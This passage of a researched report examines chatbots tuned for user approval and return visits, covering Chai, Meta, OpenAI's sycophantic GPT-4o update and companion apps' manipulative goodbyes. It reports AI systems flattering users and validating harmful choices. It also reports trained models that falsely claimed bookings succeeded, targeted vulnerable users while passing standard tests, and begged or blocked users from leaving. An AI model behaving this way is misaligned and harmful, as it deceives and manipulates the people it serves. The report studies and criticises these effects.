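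## Chatbots tuned on user approval and return visits

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its chatbot ChatGPT because the update had made it sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI then published an account of its tests and its reasons for releasing the update, which is some of the information an auditor would want. The update had done well in A/B tests because the people who tried it liked it.

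### How users' behaviour shapes a chatbot

A company first trains a chatbot's language model to predict text, then adjusts it to give better replies. What users do can affect the result in several ways:

- Reward in training: the company records how users react to replies and trains a reward model, a program that predicts the reaction to a new reply. It then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher.
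- Choice between versions: the company runs an A/B test and releases the version with better ratings or more return visits. A measure can shape the chatbot this way even if nobody used it in training.
- Product features: memory lets the chatbot fit its replies to what a user told it weeks ago. An app can also message users first, which may bring them back without any change to the model.

A thumbs-up shows that a user approved of one reply, while coming back the next day is a sign of engagement, which can reflect usefulness, habit or loneliness.

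Approval and engagement are only loosely connected. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied new users of the chatbot Meta AI, who can mark a reply with a heart. When the share of replies a user marked on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. If 40 percent of users normally stay that long, 8 percent higher odds would mean about 42 percent. Ten points is a very large difference, since only about one message in a thousand gets a heart.

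### Chai's experiments

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how the company tuned its chatbot to keep users engaged, and released the data. They further trained GPT-J, an openly available language model, on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

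Irvine and colleagues had the chatbot draft four replies to each message and used a small reward model to pick the one to send. They did not retrain the chatbot itself on users' behaviour, but trained the reward model on millions of past replies, which a program labelled automatically. In one version, the last one or two replies before a user left counted as failures and all earlier ones as successes. This was so even if the user had left for an unrelated reason, such as to catch a bus, much as EOMM counted a player who went to bed as churned. In another version, a reply counted as a failure if the user had pressed the button that asks for a new one.

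In a 30-day A/B test on new users, Chai compared three reward models with the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 percent of users had been active on day 30 with the plain chatbot, about 13 percent would have been active with the best reward model. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, but the gap between the last two could be due to chance.

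The target that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. A reply that ends on a question or a cliffhanger can prolong a chat even if it isn't any good, whereas a user who asks for a new reply is clearly dissatisfied. A company that tuned for long conversations to bring people back would have picked the wrong proxy.

Chai also measured approval by asking users to rate 5 percent of replies from one to four stars, and 84 percent of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to favor four-star replies had no detectable effect on conversation length. One trained to favor replies with at least three stars, and so to avoid the worst ones, lengthened conversations by about 10 percent.

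With more training data, Chai achieved larger gains in conversation length, up to 70 percent. Irvine and colleagues argue that a social chatbot exists to entertain, so engagement is the right thing to optimise. That is reasonable for users who want an evening's entertainment, but the measurements can't distinguish them from users who meant to stop an hour earlier.

### Hearts as a reward

Han and colleagues went further than Chai by retraining the chatbot itself on approval. They built a reward model that predicts hearts and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of Meta AI, trained with the heart score weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

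In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the higher one by 28 percent. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. According to the paper's introduction, the gain of up to 28 percent came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but scores for both fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight.

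Some conflict with safety was predictable, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right. More strangely, when training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so training probably rewarded the chatbot for saying goodbye. Tuning for longer conversations would instead reward a chatbot for delaying a user who wants to leave.

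### OpenAI's update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with many reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

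Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90 percent of the weight and user approval has the rest, the frank reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence about the new version:

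- Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style but did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem.

Despite a few people's unfavourable impressions, OpenAI launched the update, which had good metrics. It later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

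OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This would help if people enjoy flattery for a day and tire of it within a month. But long-term satisfaction also has to be measured, and the easiest measure to collect, return visits, had apparently favoured the sycophantic version too.

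### The part that return visits played

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company chose the update. Engineers had built many candidates and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of the standout version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the people running ChatGPT considered the rate of daily or weekly return an important measure.

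A team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI gave more weight to performance metrics than to this objection. OpenAI's account mentions only "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests record, so the claim about daily return rests on the word of four employees. Their claim is consistent with the company's account.

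OpenAI told the Times that its aim is "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks return visits because it sees them as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. That reasoning has some merit, since people who keep getting bad answers have a reason to leave. But if the employees are right, return visits rose for a version that OpenAI withdrew within days. Activision also relied on retention to judge its matchmaking, but it could check the result against how often players quit and how lopsided their matches were. OpenAI had fewer such checks, though it could have had a test for sycophancy, since its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

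The rollback did not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. It kept that version because an older one would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how much of the harm came from sycophancy or from any particular update. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test that gave a new version to 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. If the new version made all of them much worse, the average rating would barely move, and some of them might rate it highly.

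In an earlier study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. Either way, a company that judged satisfaction by usage alone would have counted the heaviest users among its most satisfied customers.

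In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

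### What training on user ratings can produce

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested how far this kind of training could go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, and the researchers then trained it to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. Most conversations had one or two exchanges.

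They built four settings in which the ratings were flawed in a particular way.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
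| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

At the start, the model behaved well in nearly all of these settings. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Similar training had the same effect on Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

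It is unrealistic to assume that every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also split the therapy users into two groups. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, and as few as 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2 percent and sound advice to everyone else. It could identify the vulnerable users from background text that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the text did not call them gullible.

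An example shows why training leads a model to treat such a small group differently. Suppose 80 percent of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10 percent approve of harmful encouragement, while 20 percent of vulnerable users approve of sound advice and 90 percent approve of harmful encouragement. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, giving everyone sound advice earns approval from 78.8 percent of users, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns it from 11.6 percent. Giving harmful encouragement only to the vulnerable users and sound advice to the rest earns approval from 80.2 percent. This is only 1.4 points more than sound advice for everyone earns, but training for approval will still favour it if the model can tell the two groups apart.

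Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often did not move even when every simulated user had rewarded harmful replies. When only 2 percent had, the trained models scored no differently from the original. The tests did not contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Reading real conversations at random would also be a weak check, because a sample of 100 has a 13 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2 percent of users, and a 93 percent chance if the group makes up 0.07 percent. An auditor looking for a matchmaking rule that targets a few players has the same difficulty.

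The researchers' remedies worked only in part. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting but improved the models' scores on the public tests. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

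When Williams and colleagues let the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. This is weak evidence about intent, one of Carroll and colleagues' conditions for manipulation, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at the reply. The incentive is much clearer, since the ratings rewarded the behaviour.

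These experiments show that training on ratings can teach a model to single out vulnerable users, but not that any company's chatbot has learned to. The users were simulated, and the models were small even by the standards of the time. The training rewarded immediate approval rather than return visits. When the researchers tried optimising over up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce a clear increase in harm. Real companies also use many signals besides ratings, as OpenAI did. Its update resembled the milder behaviours in the experiments and reached everyone, which is probably why users noticed within days. A version that flattered only 2 percent of users might have lasted much longer.

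### Sycophancy and engagement targets in 2026

Newer models still had the problem in 2026. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda, summarises a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and four other researchers published in Science in March. The researchers gave real requests for personal advice to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Human respondents said the person asking was in the right 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. For about 2,000 Reddit stories in which most commenters had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

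The researchers then ran experiments with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up with the other person. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75 to 50 percent. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and wanted to use it again. Saying they want to use it again is weaker evidence than actually returning, but it is consistent with the reports about HH. The people who didn't get an apology never rate the chatbot, so the company doesn't measure the harm to them.

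Meta has been open about tuning some chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. According to the paper, these models, unlike those built for practical tasks, are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. Users' behaviour was a noisier signal, so Meta used it mostly to select training examples, based on the predicted chance that a user would continue the chat within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

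Seven of the eight model versions that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 beat the existing model in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in what Meta calls engagement breadth and 19.4 percent in what it calls engagement depth. Some of the gain may come from a better product, because the share of instructions that the characters followed rose from 59.2 to 84.8 percent over the same project, and people who create a character presumably want it to behave as they specified. The tests were too short to show whether users would still be glad of the habit after a year.

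OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. However, the company still tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and had already promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

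In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* repeated the promise in a stronger form: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This does not cover return visits. Someone who uses the app for two minutes every day spends 14 minutes a week there, less than someone who has a single 20-minute session, but visits seven times as often. Chai's results also suggest that time spent and return visits can respond quite differently to the same change.

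### Advertising

Advertising gives OpenAI a new reason to want frequent visits. A subscriber pays the same however often they use ChatGPT, as long as they don't cancel, but each conversation that carries an ad brings in more money. By August 31, 2026, less than 200 days after launch, ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). With more than a billion weekly users, that is under a dollar per user per year, compared with $96 for a year of the cheapest US subscription, which also carries ads. The incentive is still small for each user, but it is growing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October, put the number of advertisers so far at over 100,000.

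NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if a company trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says it does not do this, and that its ads are labelled, separate from ChatGPT's answers and have no influence on them. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. The company reports that its measures of trust stayed strong as ads expanded, but gives no figures.

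Advertising could still have an indirect influence even if the promise held for every answer. If OpenAI chooses between versions of a model partly by how often users return, it will tend to choose versions that also show more ads. The system that picks the ads is also an optimiser. It uses the current conversation and, where a user's settings allow, other information from their use of ChatGPT. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or have the system aim for a result they want, such as a sale.

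In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. Users choose to start these conversations, so the influence is less covert than a hidden bias in ordinary answers would be. But the sponsor has a stake in what users do next, and someone who has just gotten advice from ChatGPT may trust the sponsor's agent just as much.

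## How companion apps respond when users say goodbye

Companion apps are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they have a clear incentive to keep people talking. A user who types "I'm going to head off now" wants to leave, so the reply is a good place to look for a conflict between the user's wishes and the company's. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, recorded how six of these apps reply to a goodbye, then tested the same kinds of reply on people.

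The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to software by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". These expressions appeared in 23.2 percent of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, 11.5 percent of those with Flourish, a wellness companion, and 11.8 percent of those from an earlier study of loneliness. The paper later says that nearly a quarter of users said goodbye, but the figure for the three sets combined is about 13 percent of conversations.

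More than 50 percent of the longest conversations included a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more engaged users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. That may be so, but a long conversation also gives a search program more chances to find a phrase that matches a goodbye.

### The audit

De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies from each app. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a prepared goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The abstract calls these "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. Two of the researchers read every reply and looked for six kinds of manipulation. The table shows how common each kind was among the 374 replies they judged manipulative.

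| Kind of reply | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3.2% |

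The shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some replies must have counted under more than one kind.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply 59 percent of the time, Talkie 57 percent, Replika 31 percent, Character.ai 26.5 percent and Chai 13.5 percent, while Flourish never did. The paper's main figure of 37.4 percent leaves out Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31.2 percent.

Whether a reply is manipulative is partly a matter of taste, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" and mean it kindly. Excluding every reply of that kind still leaves 246 manipulative replies, about a quarter of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps. The two readers agreed almost perfectly, though both knew what the study expected to find. The audit recorded only one reply per conversation, so it can't show whether a companion stops trying to keep the user after a second goodbye.

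### What the replies do to people

In the first experiment, 1,161 people each chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers built on GPT-4. They then had to pick one of three goodbyes and send it. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, assigned at random. Participants could then leave by clicking a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

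| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell, by more than chance would explain. The paper's best-known result, a 14-fold increase in engagement, refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. The ratio is so large partly because hardly anyone answered the friendly farewell. The "one more thing" reply added 3.4 short messages and 82 seconds. The experiment did not test whether it would work every day, but if it did, the extra time would come to about eight hours a year.

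The study told participants to say goodbye, so they weren't trying to leave of their own accord. Some may have written back because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Others had already earned their fee and may have left faster than someone who is fond of their companion. The effect in a real app could be smaller or larger than in the study.

A second experiment, with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population, compared the "one more thing" reply with a neutral farewell after either 5 or 15 minutes of chat. The reply prolonged the conversation about equally after the shorter and longer chats, so it worked even without much of a relationship.

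### Why people stayed

After the first experiment, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when the reply arrived, and whether continuing had seemed enjoyable. De Freitas and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which checks whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. Curiosity helped to explain the effect of "one more thing". Anger helped to explain why people wrote more messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which would fit with people writing a sharp answer and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped to explain the effects of the replies.

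In the second experiment, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale. It kept people in the conversation, but their enjoyment stayed near 57 whichever reply they got.

Curiosity seems to account for only a small part of the effect. When the statistical model included both feelings, curiosity accounted for six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages. That is less than a tenth of the reply's total effect, if the total was about the same as in the first experiment.

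Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants wrote back after a manipulative reply in the first experiment. About 43 percent of these participants answered politely, and 75 percent repeated that they were leaving. One told the needy version of Jessie, "You have been more than enough." The researchers classed every answer to "one more thing" as curious, but "Sure what is it?" is also the polite reply. They didn't include politeness in the mediation analysis of either experiment.

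### The cost to the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion app and rated their reactions from 0 to 100. Differences of less than six points from the ratings for the neutral reply could be due to chance.

| Reply | Would stop using the app | Would warn others | Company is liable | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral ("Okay. That's all for now") | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
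| Fear of missing out | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Premature exit | 48 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Pressure to respond | 60 | 52 | 61 | 20 |
| Emotional neglect | 70 | 62 | 76 | 31 |
| Physical restraint | 74 | 67 | 76 | 37 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companies get longer conversations now but risk losing users later. This holds for the needy and coercive replies, but the "one more thing" replies prolonged conversations the most and did not detectably raise that risk. A company that A/B tested farewells and tracked both conversation length and retention might therefore drop the coercive replies and keep the "one more thing" replies.

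The comparison may make the cliffhanger look better than it is, because the neutral reply was colder than the friendly farewell in the first experiment. The ratings also reflect only what people said they would do while imagining an app they had never used. Papaya's case showed how readily people say in a survey that they would quit.

Participants rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, but this didn't make them want to leave the app. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation, which is a little too strong given these ratings.

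Noticing the manipulation seems to help people leave. According to a later abstract of the research in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity prolongs a chat less when people think the app is trying to manipulate them. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) said that learning about manipulative goodbyes had started to push them away from such apps.

### People in long relationships with a companion

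Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to a companion for a year than to someone who met Jessie 15 minutes ago. According to the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, De Freitas has since argued that companions appear to need care as well as give it, which can make users feel responsible for them.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did. After Replika's farewell, another woman began to doubt her decision to delete it. When she logged in again several years later, it told her it had missed her.

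A third woman described arguments in which her companion blocked her and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she then had to pay for more. This is the most direct link to revenue in any of the accounts, but it doesn't show that the company meant the arguments to sell messages.

The interviews can't show how common such behaviour is. Chen and Hiniker interviewed few people, and recruited some of them because they had posted about their relationships online. The study also doesn't replicate the audit, since it didn't count replies to goodbyes. Chen and Hiniker write that companions are "designed to hold on tightly to their users", but users can report only what a companion did, not why.

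### Where the replies come from

A companion might beg a user to stay because training rewarded long conversations, because its developer prompted it to act attached, or because it learned from human writing how people in love react when a partner leaves. De Freitas and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct, and their paper includes no response from the companies, whose prompts and training records could show the cause.

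Training for engagement could produce replies that try to keep users from leaving, without anyone intending it. In one version of Chai's 2023 training method, the last reply before a user left counted as a failure. A reply of "take care" would nearly always count as a failure because the user then leaves, while "before you go" would count as a success whenever the user wrote back.

However, the audit gives little support to this explanation. Of the five apps that manipulated users, Chai did so least often, although it may have changed its method by 2025. If the apps had tuned their farewells to prolong conversations, "one more thing" would probably also have been the most common reply, since it worked best by far. Instead, "You're leaving already?" was more than twice as common, though it worked much less well.

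Some of the replies probably imitate human writing. A companion that grabs the user's arm is following a convention of online role-play, and fiction has many lovers who refuse to let a partner leave. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and a possessive reply may have suited the character. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had dated a character that another user had based on a mentally ill man in a novel, and it threatened to kill itself when she tried to break up.

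The company is still partly responsible in such a case, because it decides which characters to promote. If it ranks characters by how much people chat with them, clingy ones could rise to the top even though nobody trained the model to be clingy.

Flourish's result shows that a companion app can work without these replies. Flourish focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium add-ons at the time. One such app is not enough to tell which of these differences mattered, or whether Flourish just used a different model or prompt.

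Other features that discourage leaving are easier to trace to developers. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps in *Playing Games with My Heart* and found substantial manipulative design in all of them. In HiWaifu, a pop-up suggests similar characters every time the user closes a chat. Someone had to program that pop-up, so it can't be a behaviour that a language model picked up from novels.

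### What regulators have done

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm and what they tell users. Of the apps in the audit, only Character.ai belongs to one of these companies. Such orders gather facts for a study and don't restrict products. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings.

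About a year later, the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). The investigation concerns consumer and safety risks in general rather than companions specifically.

California's SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. Most of it deals with disclosure and self-harm:

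- Operators must tell users that a companion is not human if a reasonable person might think it was.
- They must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and publish it.
- If they know that a user is a minor, they must give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

Only the break reminder concerns engagement. An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and companions that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that people injured by a violation can sue without waiting for a regulator. But the law does not forbid a companion to say "Please don't leave," so that message alone would not give them grounds to sue under it.

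New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires companion apps to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Apps must also remind users, including adults, at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterward that the companion is not human. The law does not limit attempts to prolong a conversation.

These reminders do little about manipulative replies to goodbyes. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Karpas that very few users believe they are talking to a person, and that knowing they are talking to an AI doesn't change how they respond. Jessie's participants knew they were chatting with an AI, and a reminder after three hours would have come far too late for them.

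Karpas reports that lawmakers in nearly every US state have proposed chatbot bills in the past two years, most of them about disclosure. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that differing state laws would burden companies and still fail to protect children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. A rule about goodbyes could be one of those safeguards, because the harm is specific and a regulator could repeat the audit to check compliance.

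China has gone furthest in regulating engagement itself. In December 2025 it published draft rules that target addiction and other psychological harms, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). Under the draft, providers could not make addiction a design goal or obstruct a user who wanted to leave, and they would have to stop promptly when the user asked to leave by button or keyword. The rules on leaving would apply directly to a reply like "No, you're not going."

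Five Chinese agencies issued the final measures on April 10, 2026, which took effect on July 15. The authorities were responding to risks that include emotional dependency, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Article 10 sets design requirements for providers' services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*. Just Security, a US law and policy site, argues that the United States should likewise treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of all ages, instead of focusing on children and suicide.

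The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. An extra minute and a half of chat probably doesn't meet that threshold, but a suicide threat might. The planned Digital Fairness Act could address addictive design more directly.

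## How to tell whether an optimiser works against its users

Easier boards brought players back to a puzzle game, and a promise of "one more thing" kept people talking to a chatbot. Both raised measured use, but neither result shows whether people were better off. Five tests can help to find out:

- Informed choice: would users continue if they knew how the system works?
- Separate outcomes: does a randomised change that raises engagement also raise later satisfaction or well-being, or reduce regret?
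- Removal: which behaviour disappears when the developer takes out the engagement objective?
- Distribution: who loses when the average user gains?
- Concealment: does the operator hide the mechanism because it works only when hidden?

### Equal use, opposite value

A count of minutes or matches cannot replace these tests. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which models a user whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences. They compare an online platform to a party host. A guest who empties a bowl of crisps might want another, or might wish the host would move the bowl out of reach. A host who considers only how much the guest ate will refill the bowl in both cases.

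In the model, a user consumes one item after another, such as videos. Four numbers matter:

- v is what an item is worth to the user while they still want more.
- W is what the same time would be worth to them elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user still wants another. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing to them.
- p is the chance that an item triggers an impulse to continue, whether or not the user wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

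A session starts with items the user wants, 1/(1 − q) of them on average. Then come the items they consume only on impulse, p/(1 − p) on average. This gives

engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, so a wanted item leaves the user 1 better off and an unwanted one leaves them 1 worse off. Two products can then have the same engagement and opposite value:

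| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wanting another item, q | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of an impulse to continue, p | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| Wanted items per session | 4 | 2 |
| Unwanted items per session | 2 | 4 |
| Engagement | 6 | 6 |
| Value to the user | +2 | −2 |

An A/B test that counted items would show no difference between the two products. But in the model, a user who knows that product B will leave them worse off never opens it. Product B is opened only by people who misjudge it or who arrive without deciding to, perhaps through a video a friend shared.

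An optimiser can also turn a good product into a worthless one. With v at 2, q at 3/4 and no moreishness, the user consumes 4 items with a total value of 4. If the company can change only p, engagement peaks at p = 0.8, where the user consumes 8 items and gains nothing. Any further increase makes the user quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any values of q and v, as long as the product was initially worth using.

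In real products, content that is harder to put down is often more enjoyable too, so engagement and value can rise together up to a point. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of value even when users aren't acting on impulse, as when a long instructional video replaces a short one that would have been enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy but goes wrong by inferring what they want from what they do. They propose collecting a little more information, for example by asking people after a session how they feel about it. In the example, a session of one item is worth 1 to the user of either product. A session of 12 items is worth about +3.7 on average with product A and −6.8 with product B, so even a small survey could distinguish the two. A company can also insert breaks and see how many people leave immediately, or check whether fewer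 people visit as sessions get longer.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, a theoretical paper from 2025, examines how far ahead users look when they try to steer an algorithm towards what they want. In its model, users can foresee how much they will lose per visit on average. It concludes that far-sighted users can limit their regret to a fixed amount, while short-sighted ones keep consuming whatever tempts them.

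### What people use and what they value

The best evidence on overuse comes from social media. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded how long they spent on each app. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

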